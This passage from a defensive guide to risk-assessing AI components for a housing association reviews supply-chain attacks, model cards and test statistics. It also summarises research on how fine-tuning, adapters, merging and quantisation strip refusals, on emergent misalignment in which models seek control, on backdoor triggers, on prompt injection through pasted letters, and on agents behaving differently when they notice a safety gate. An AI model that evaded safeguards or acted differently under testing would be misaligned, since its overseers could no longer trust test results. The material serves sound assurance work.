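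Some vulnerability entries are fictitious. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog had traced 55 CVEs to one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries still reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and one had the maximum severity score of 10. Before rejecting a component over a single entry, an assessor should check whether the maintainers have confirmed it.

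### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, which exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious code collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the library. Installing 1.82.8 was enough to run it, as Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

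The first user report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over that period, so nearly half of installations fetched the newest version automatically. Those that specified an older version were unaffected.

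The checks described so far would not have stopped this attack. The files came from PyPI, the official index, under the project's own name, and their hashes matched the ones listed there. No advisory was available for the first hour or so. The next day, Schaumann (2026) circulated *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* on a security mailing list, along with the formal advisory.

PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the version and hash of every package, and a "cooldown" that blocks any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been more than enough in this case, but cooldowns work only because other people install new versions first and notice problems. Organisations should exempt urgent security fixes, or the cooldown will leave them exposed to flaws that attackers already know about.

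### Model cards as evidence

The main record of a model's behaviour is usually the developer's model card. A system card describes a whole product, including filters and other safeguards around the model. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get those safeguards, so the results in a system card may not apply.

Nearly every popular model has a model card, but safety information is often limited. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% listed unsuitable uses. Headings also varied, with 97 different names for the usage section alone, so searching for a standard heading can miss relevant information.

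*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections contained only general disclaimers, with no test method or observed failures. Download counts had almost no relation to how much the cards contained, so a model's popularity is a poor substitute for reading its card.

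In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report a much lower figure. They ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that model-card fields were 19.5% complete on average. Only 39% of the models had a dataset entry. The tool may have missed information written in ordinary prose, so the cards are probably more complete than these results suggest. However, a buyer who relies on automatically generated records will have the same gaps.

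### Why a published score may not carry over

A safety score describes one version of a model, with particular instructions and settings, on a particular set of questions. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often change a model without updating its documentation, so even the developer's own card can describe an older version. The card can also be out of date if a third party has since changed the model, as with the housing association's.

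A model's rate of harmful answers can also vary by language. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 English questions and gets 20 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. Suppose also that a tenth of the association's 3,000 monthly conversations are in other languages, and that the model gives a harmful answer in 15% of those. It will then produce about 54 harmful answers a month in English and 45 in other languages, so nearly half will be in languages the developer never tested.

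The test may also measure the wrong risk. A model can reliably refuse to help make a weapon and still give a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction. For each published result, the assessor should note the version, date, language, number of questions, type of harm and whether any filters were on. If the card leaves most of these out, the score is weak evidence about another setting.

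### Why learned behaviour fits badly into vulnerability databases

The CVE programme, as quoted by the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. A software bug usually fits this definition, and someone can identify the faulty lines, write a patch and announce which version contains the fix.

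A model that gives dangerous advice in 3 conversations out of 1,000 has no faulty line of code to correct. Further training may only lower the rate and may change other behaviour. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, models also have no clear boundary between exploited and unexploited states. The same hostile prompt may fail nineteen times and work on the twentieth, so a report needs to give the success rate and the number of attempts. Severity is also hard to judge because it depends on how the model is used, and a false answer about a tenancy that would be trivial in a short story is serious on a tenants' helpline.

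NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models concern the software around them. If an attacker extracts private training data by asking thousands of questions, NVIDIA would blame the application that allowed the questions. It also argues that such weaknesses affect all models, so a separate CVE for each model would give defenders nothing to act on. The one possible exception it allows is a deliberately poisoned model, because that is a specific file people can identify and stop using.

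Under a similar policy, OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVEs to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or hallucinations, and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its own servers. A customer who rents a model may therefore never see a public record of a flaw that the provider has fixed.

NVIDIA is right that a CVE entry is a poor place for a failure rate, and 100,000 entries a year is already more than NIST can handle. But NVIDIA publishes models itself, and its argument leaves a practical gap. An organisation that builds an application around a model needs a record, in CVE or elsewhere, of which attacks work on that model and how often, because these differ between models.

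The alternatives are limited so far. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports about security, ethics and performance. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and noted that it doesn't cover deployment. A search there for a recent model will almost certainly find nothing. Some researchers would replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended scope, so that a database could include bias as well as security problems.

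Researchers also need a way to report the problems they find to vendors. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 17% made clear which AI problems they accept reports about. Another 44% didn't mention AI problems, and 39% rejected such reports or had no channel for them. As a result, researchers have probably found many weaknesses that buyers can't look up.

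MITRE ATLAS and the incident databases are more helpful if the assessor searches them by use instead of by model. An assessor can go through the attack methods in ATLAS and ask which ones the planned system would allow, though ATLAS can't show whether a particular model is weak. Incident reports show which mistakes matter in practice. In March 2024, for example, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for businesses had told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there. A housing provider should test for mistakes like that whichever model it chooses.

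### Personal data and licences

Data protection law may require a separate record. In the UK, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to individuals and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before the processing begins. For an AI component, the questions include whether the model could repeat personal data from its training, where suppliers store the messages they receive, and for how long.

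Licences can also rule a component out. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The two sometimes conflict. The Apache 2.0 licence grants broad rights to use a model for any purpose, so a separate policy that forbids certain uses may have no legal force. A model can also inherit terms from the models it was built from. Some smaller DeepSeek models, for instance, come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of the model they started from. The assessor should therefore read the licence of every model in the lineage.

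### The housing association's list of known risks

Suppose the housing association searches all these sources for its eight components and finds the following.

| Item | What the search found | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model: file | GGUF format with a chat template; no scanner alarms | No known risk; read the template before loading |
| Chat model: original version | The developer's card reports safety tests in English | Record exists, but for another version |
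| Chat model: fine-tuned and compressed version | The third party's page has no test results | **No record** |
| Embedding model | Available as pickle and as safetensors; no reports about its behaviour | Known unsafe format, so use safetensors; **no record** on behaviour |
| Inference library | One advisory, about templates in model files | Fixed in the version the association plans to install |
| Five tools | No public advisories; the suppliers run them on their own servers | **No record**; ask each supplier about past flaws |
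| Complete assistant | ATLAS lists indirect prompt injection, and the assistant can read records and send email | Known method of attack; **no record** for this combination |
| Licence | The third party's page gives Apache 2.0, but the original licence restricts some uses | Conflict; ask the third party, and follow the stricter terms meanwhile |

"No record" has to stay in the list as an open question, because it may mean only that nobody looked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 obscure fine-tuned models have a serious weakness, and somebody has found and published one in ten of those weaknesses. Then 5 models have a record and 995 don't, but 45 of those 995 also have a serious weakness. An empty search is therefore very weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability of a serious weakness only from 5% to about 4.5%.

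If people find and publish nine in ten serious weaknesses in widely used libraries, however, only 5 of the 955 libraries without a record are weak, or about 0.5%. The association can therefore be somewhat reassured when a search finds no record for its inference library, but hardly at all when a search finds none for its chat model. It writes down the date of each search and subscribes to the library's advisories, since a version with no record today may have one tomorrow.

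## Model states, and why testing the designed behaviour is not enough

Buyers usually test a model in the form and setting they plan to use, but a change to the weights, the instructions or the text the model has already read can change its behaviour. Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. An assessor therefore has to ask which conditions the model could end up in and how many of them the tests covered.

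### The three parts of a model state

A model state is one combination of:

- the weights, meaning the exact numbers in memory after any fine-tuning, adapter or compression
- the configuration, which includes the standing instructions (the system prompt), the connected tools and their permissions, any filters, and the settings of the software that runs the model
- the context, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it produces its next output, such as the conversation so far, retrieved documents, results from tools and the latest message.

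In symbols, a state is s = (w, c, x). A state gives each possible output a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same state can produce different answers. If a state leads to a harmful answer one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also counts the way a server runs the model as part of the set-up, because processing several requests in one batch can change the outputs.

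Each new message or tool result changes the context, so a conversation in which the model replies ten times passes through at least ten states, even if the weights and settings stay the same. These changes can greatly affect the model's behaviour. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how planted text affects agents, which are models that act through tools. An injected cue turned 3.6% of passes into failures when placed in the body of an email and 24.3% when placed in a text message. The researchers did not check whether a reader would find the cues natural, so the percentages may not carry over to real messages. Still, a buyer who tested only emails would have badly underestimated the effect of cues in text messages.

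A test can also overestimate the risk. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an agent worked for up to seven steps and left its files to a second agent, which continued for up to eight. The second agent broke the rules of the test environment in 11.5% of these relays, but in 17.8% of runs when it was tested alone with a clean workspace. When the researchers started it from saved copies of the first agent's workspace, the rate was about 11.8%, close to the rate in the relays.

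### Designed, expected, tested and reachable states

People who disagree about whether a model has been "properly tested" often have different sets of states in mind. There are four worth separating.

| Set | States it contains | Example from the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Those the maker built the component for | The fine-tuned model answers a short customer-service question |
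| Expected | Those the buyer has in mind | A tenant asks about rent in English or Polish, and all five tools work |
| Tested | Those in which someone has run the model and recorded the result | The original developer's model answers safety questions in English |
| Reachable | Those that could occur in the planned use, by accident, through a later change or because of an attacker | A tenant pastes in a letter that contains hidden instructions while the records tool is down |

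The sets overlap less than a buyer might hope. The association expects the assistant to answer in Polish, but the third party may have designed it for English only. The recorded safety tests used the original developer's uncompressed weights, which the association does not plan to run, so no test recorded so far covers a state that the association can reach.

The association's own tests would create some overlap. But staff tend to write test questions about the conversations they expect, so their tests usually cover the expected set again and leave the rest of the reachable set untested.

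### What the European standard and its guides ask for

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 of ETSI's standard requires developers to manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities" (functions that the system doesn't need), where more functionality means more risk. The association should probably assume that this duty applies to it, since connecting a model to its own tools may make it a developer.

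ETSI's guide suggests ways to meet this requirement. A text-based support chatbot should block speech functions, and a fraud detection company that analyses only transactions should remove or disable image processing. A large provider can offer a separate text-only connection, and a fixed set of voices instead of voice cloning. These measures work well because ordinary software can refuse an image or sound file regardless of how the model would have handled it.

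In its fourth example, the guide advises the developer of a legal model to disable general-purpose use. This is harder to carry out, because every request to a language model arrives through the same text box and there is no switch for general-purpose use. The developer can train the model to refuse or add a filter that classifies requests, but either measure may work in one state and fail in another.

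Two other provisions cover more than designed behaviour. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling, a structured search for what could go wrong, to cover the risks of any new or updated setting. In the guide, ETSI applies this even to a change in how a chatbot collects user feedback, because someone could attack the system through the new input field.

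In the guide's commentary on permissions, under provision 5.1.2-6, ETSI makes its broadest request, for an assessment of "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". The same sentence appears in the earlier UK guide by Sotiropoulos, whose list of terms does not define a model state. The standard itself has no such wording, so an organisation can comply with it without assessing every state.

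### Counting the association's states

Even a coarse count gives a large number. Suppose the association might run three versions of the weights: the third party's current model, its next release, and the original model as compressed by the association. It has four system prompts, for everyday questions, rent arrears, out-of-hours repairs and an older version kept as a fallback. Each of the five tools can be on or off, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. Conversations can be in English or Polish, and short, medium or long. The total is

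3 × 4 × 32 × 2 × 3 = 2,304

combinations, before anyone has chosen an input. A sixth tool would double it.

If the association asked 100 questions in each combination, it would have 230,400 answers to check. At 30 seconds an answer, this would take one person 1,920 hours, or about a year of work. Another model could mark the answers much faster, but the association would then have to find out how often that model makes mistakes. Each combination still contains a vast number of states, because all short English conversations are counted as one.

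The association plans to leave all five tools on, but the suppliers run them on their own servers, so any of the 32 tool combinations could occur. If each tool is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all five work in 0.99^5, or 95.1%, of conversations. In the other 4.9%, about 1,760 conversations a year, at least one tool is missing. Only one is missing in about 98% of these, so the association would cover that share by testing each single outage. The states that matter most in ordinary use are often a small and fairly predictable part of the full set, though an attacker may prefer the others.

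### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the association could see up to about 36 failures in its 36,000 conversations a year. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that.

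The earlier example assumed that somebody's details go to the wrong person in one conversation in 10,000. An assistant with that flaw would pass 3,000 tests without a failure about 74% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the association would need about 30,000 clean tests. If it had 100 clean tests for each of the 2,304 combinations, the upper bound for any one combination would be about 3%.

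The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the assistant always fails in 1% of the configurations it will run in. A tester who picks one configuration at random and runs 3,000 tests in it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead picks a configuration at random for each test, there is a 95% chance of finding the flaw within 300 tests. A buyer who sees "3,000 tests passed" should therefore ask how many configurations the tests covered.

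Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to measuring software safety through random failures, as engineers do for hardware. Hardware parts can wear out at random, but a software failure is caused by the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The objection is fair, but the 3/n bound does not require the flaw to be random. The test inputs can be chosen at random instead, and the bound is then an upper limit on how often ordinary use will run into a flaw. It does not help to find the flaw or judge how serious it is.

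For harm that takes several steps, the bound also depends on what the system remembers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 further attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, that number falls to 10. The association's repair log could preserve progress in this way, because text that an attacker plants in one conversation may still be there in the next.

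All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it. The assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one ordinary input in a billion. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it in the first message, but the chance that 3,000 ordinary test inputs include it is about 3 in a million. A tester would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of including it, which would take 95 years at one input per second.

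### Conditions that nobody tested

Suppose now that the tests include some of the conditions that occur in use and leave out others. Zhao and colleagues derive the range of harm rates that such evidence allows. Their result covers signs that tell an agent whether it is in a test, among other things, but it applies to any condition that the organisation records. Let B be the harmful outcome and U the set of conditions that occur in use but never in testing. The probability of harm in use then lies between

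c_B and c_B + P_dep(U).

To get c_B, the assessor multiplies the harm rate in each tested condition by that condition's share of real use and adds up the results. P_dep(U) is the share of real use that is in untested conditions. The lower end of the range applies if the model never causes harm in those conditions, and the upper end applies if it always does.

Suppose the association tests its assistant in three of four conditions.

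| Condition | Share of conversations | Harm rate in tests | Contribution to overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| English, long | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Polish, short | 7% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| Polish, long | 3% | Not tested | 0% to 3% |
| **All conversations** | **100%** | | **0.24% to 3.24%** |

That is between 86 and 1,166 harmful conversations a year. More tests in the first three conditions would make the 0.24% estimate more precise, but the range would stay 3 percentage points wide. A hundred tests in a neglected condition can narrow the range more than thousands in a familiar one. Suppose the association tests 100 long Polish conversations and finds 2 harmful ones. The 95% interval for that condition is wide, from about 0.2% to 7%, but the condition makes up only 3% of use, so the yearly range shrinks to about 89 to 162 harmful conversations,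 if the other three rates are accurate.

The upper end of 1,166 is very pessimistic, since nobody expects the assistant to fail in every long Polish conversation. An assessor with good reason to think that similar conditions produce similar behaviour can argue for a narrower range, but should write the reason down, because it doesn't come from the tests. For a backdoor trigger, however, the upper end is quite realistic. An attacker also changes the shares, because a condition that makes up a millionth of ordinary use can make up 100% of the attacker's conversations if the attacker can create it at will.

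The calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use whenever the recorded condition is the same. Zhao and colleagues show that otherwise the test results place no limit on behaviour in use. The model's behaviour could differ if, for example, it responds to some sign of a test that nobody recorded. In one of their experiments, the researchers mentioned a safety gate in an agent's prompt, and the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more often than they had predicted from the records of agents that had not been told about the gate.

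### Four readings of "all possible states"

Taken literally, the guide's phrase would require testing every state. With enough time and money, the association could test its 2,304 combinations, but not every conversation possible within them. Exhaustive testing is feasible only for a small part of the state, such as the list of approved system prompts.

A more practical reading is that the tests should cover every dimension along which states differ. Four well-chosen set-ups are enough to include each of the association's weight versions, prompts, languages and conversation lengths at least once, with each tool both on and off. These tests would reveal, for example, that the assistant can't handle Polish. But the records and email tools might never be on together in those four set-ups, and the most serious harm requires both. Combination testing reduces this problem by covering pairs or larger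 groups of values.

Assessors can also search for the system's worst state. They might paste instructions into a repair request, switch languages halfway through a conversation, or disconnect a tool just before the assistant needs it. Most organisations can do this on some scale, and a single success is solid evidence of a weakness. A failed search is harder to interpret because the result depends on the assessors' skill and time, and a real attacker may have more of both.

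Under the last reading, the organisation has to limit the harm that the model can cause in any state. Suppose the records system lets the assistant open only the record of the tenant who has logged in, and the email tool sends only to addresses on that record. A hidden instruction may still take over the assistant, but the assistant can't email one tenant's file to a stranger. The association doesn't have to know which state the model is in, provided that ordinary software enforces both limits, because another AI model would have untested states of its own.

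I think this last reading fits the guide best, because ETSI placed the sentence under a provision on permissions, where it explains that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them. Elsewhere the guide sets stricter controls when more is at stake. A chatbot that books appointments gets a function for cancelling them, while one that offers customers personalised packages needs a member of staff to approve each offer first.

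Restricting the assistant's permissions does little to prevent harm from what it says. It can tell a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction without using a tool or exceeding its permissions. To reduce such harms, the association has to rely on test coverage and on searching for bad states, and accept that it will not find them all.

### The case for a defined operating domain

A reasonable argument against assessing so many states is that risk depends on use, so an assessor should first define where and how the system will operate, and then assess it within those limits. Engineers of self-driving cars call these limits an operational design domain, which might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argued that without a defined domain, evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" because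 the model has too many possible applications.

ETSI's 2025 guide rates risks by use in much the same way. It rates bias and indirect prompt injection as high risks in a recruitment chatbot, but low risks in one that summarises internal documents. Rating risks by use saves a great deal of work, because the association can decide whether to use its model for rent enquiries without knowing how well it writes computer viruses.

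The calculations above also require a specified domain. An assessor needs to describe the use to judge whether tests resemble it, and needs to list the conditions and estimate their shares to calculate P_dep(U). An assessor who tried to cover all states of a model in all possible applications would have no sensible way to choose the next test.

Describing an operating domain is difficult. According to Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, an operating domain rests on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limits to expect. It will therefore tend to leave out variations nobody thought of. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the task extremely challenging for complex systems and note that the result is often incomplete.

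Even a good description covers states that its writers would not recognise as risky. Suppose the association limits its assistant to questions from logged-in tenants about rent, repairs and tenancies, and two tenants use it exactly as intended. One pastes in a letter from a contractor, unaware that it contains hidden instructions. The other has been discussing the same leak for three weeks, and the conversation is now longer than any in the tests.

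In a third case, harm occurs without an attacker or a malfunction. Two people hold a joint tenancy, and one has moved out to escape the other. The partner who stayed logs in and asks for a copy of the latest letter on the shared record. The assistant emails it to an address on that record, as designed, and the letter contains the new address of the partner who left. The limits on records and email addresses don't prevent this, because the request satisfies both. Khlaaf insists that safety work must include harm from a system that does what its makers intended. Her proposal also uses the domain to explore how a system might leave its safe limits, so it would be unfair to read it as permission to ignore everything outside them.

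An operating domain is most useful when something enforces it. A self-driving system can refuse to start on a road outside its domain, but a chat box accepts whatever people type. The association can check whether anything enforces each limit in its description.

| Limit | What enforces it | What remains reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Approved weights only | The software refuses a file with a different hash | The approved version, until someone approves another |
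| Text only | The web page and the server reject other files | Any text, including pasted letters |
| No long conversations | The server ends the conversation at a set length | Short and medium conversations |
| English and Polish only | An instruction to the model | Other languages, and mixtures |
| Housing questions only | An instruction to the model | Any subject |
| The tenant's own record only | The records system checks the login | Everything on the record, including a joint tenant's details |

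Fixing the weights and ending long conversations reduces the association's count from 2,304 combinations to 512. The association does not have to test the excluded combinations while these limits hold, but provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires it to look at the risks again if it changes the limits. The two limits that depend on an instruction to the model do not reduce the count, because the model may not follow the instruction in every state. The association needs to test those two limits. It also needs to decide, before it connects the email tool, what the assistant may send to joint tenants.

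## How fine-tuning, compression and other changes alter a tested model

A third party fine-tuned and compressed the housing association's model. Either step could have weakened the safeguards without the buyer noticing, because the model may still answer ordinary questions well. Microsoft and NVIDIA give the same warning about fine-tuning, merging and compression in guidance reported by Markovic. Experiments largely support the warning, but the loss of safeguards ranges from none to almost total, depending on details that a model's page seldom includes.

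| Change | What it alters | Does the hash of the main weights file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Yes |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights when the model loads | No |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Yes |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights | Yes |
| Removal of refusals | Usually the weights | Yes, unless an adapter does it |
| Serving settings | How the software runs the model | No |
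| Update by a hosted provider | Weights, instructions, filters or software | The customer has no file to hash |

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of examples more probable. If the examples contain no refusals, nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken safeguards even on harmless data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites 2024 work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the model and found that training on them made the model less safe.

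Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger replication in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless datasets, using about 1,600 examples each time, and gave each of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests. For 84 of these models, the share of requests they complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

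The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the type of data. Three of the datasets contained general instructions and answers, one contained school maths problems, and one contained medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, with 34% to 59% after training on general instructions, and with at most 1.4% after training on maths or medicine. General instruction data may teach a model to start helping with whatever it receives. OLMo-2-13B was an exception to the pattern, as the maths problems raised its compliance by 23 to 35 points. Customer-service conversations look more like general instructions than like maths problems, so the association should expect its model to refuse somewhat fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning.

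Compliance also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, it typically varied by 5 points and in one case by 26. If the third party retrains its model on the same conversations, the new release will need its own tests.

Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138. Just before the answer began, the models that had lost refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still present, but it leads to a refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning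 disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals.

The same happens in models that take spoken input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to as much as 87%, although the models could still detect the harm.

### Adapters

An adapter keeps a layer's original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million.

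This is enough to remove most refusals. Cao and colleagues used adapters of this rank for 120 of the 138 models in their experiment. One of these, a version of Ministral-8B, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%. Training all the weights did more damage. On the three general instruction datasets, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to between 53% and 84%.

Loading an adapter doesn't change the model's main file, so the file's hash still matches the approved one, even though the adapter can carry a backdoor. An organisation should record a hash for each adapter and test the model with the adapter attached.

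### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject sometimes makes it behave badly on many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws can't be the whole cause. The purpose that the examples imply also seems to matter.

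The effect also occurs in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, can cause misalignment. The resulting misconduct varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things.

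Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation, from the persona study, is that several unrelated kinds of bad data strengthen the same small set of internal patterns, which the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

Refusal tests can miss emergent misalignment, because it appears in answers to innocent questions. The association should also ask its model about matters such as broken boilers and late rent, and read the advice. It should ask many such questions, because a model that misbehaves in 6% of answers has a 54% chance of answering ten without misbehaving.

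### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. In its simplest form, the new weights are λw_A + (1 − λ)w_B, where λ is the share taken from model A. Merging takes little compute, but a safeguard trained into one of the original models may be lost.

How much of a model's safety training survives merging depends on the merging method and the model's size. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) tested merges of a model trained for safety with models trained for other skills. With simple averaging, even the 4-billion-weight version refused at most 25% of harmful requests. With another method, task arithmetic, the refusal rate reached 50% at that size but only 10% at 0.8 billion weights.

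A high refusal rate can also be misleading. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged a small model trained to refuse jailbreaks with one trained to classify levels of harm. The merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks but classified harm correctly at most 12.9% of the time, so they had become broadly unwilling to answer rather than good at recognising danger. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that two merged models with the same results on a fixed set of safety questions can perform very differently against an attacker who adapts to them.

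*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending chat models with the base models they came from lowered safety scores on toxic language but hardly changed scores on hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That may reassure a regulator worried about what the public can obtain, but a buyer who was relying on the chat model's safeguards still loses some of them.

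### Quantisation

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy allows only sixteen values within each small group of weights. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, the permitted values are 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.113 becomes 0.10. The copy contains billions of these small errors.

A compressed copy of a model can write as well as the original and still refuse fewer harmful requests, because quality scores average over long stretches of text while a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and safety in 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, accounted for seven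 of those nine but only 11 of the 51 combinations. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for GGUF files, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark. When the model was compressed to 4 bits, its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, while its instruction-following score fell by only 1 point. Compliance with other unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 prompts a difference of that size could be due to chance.

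Compression can also make a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so the drop did not reflect better judgement. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that had already begun. A version of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

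To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding errors in the two affected models with random or shuffled errors of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. The change therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors, which depends on both the model and the compression method. This explains much of the disagreement between studies, although they also use different tests. Model size may matter too, since *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently across methods.

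"4-bit" is therefore too vague a description for an assessment, and the association should find out which method the third party used. Q4_K_M would be mildly reassuring because it did not shift the results for either of the two affected models in Kaya's study, but Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks.

Compression can also affect fairness, which matters to a landlord. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models compressed to 3 bits gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the test items they had answered without bias at full precision. They also became less likely to answer "unknown" when the facts were unclear.

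Operators can cause a similar problem with a setting that does not change the weights. To save memory, serving software can compress the cache that holds a model's working data on the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on eleven models and found that safeguards could collapse suddenly, with no warning from perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. One model's safeguards failed at 6 bits, while those of another model of similar size still worked at 3 bits.

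### Models with their refusals removed

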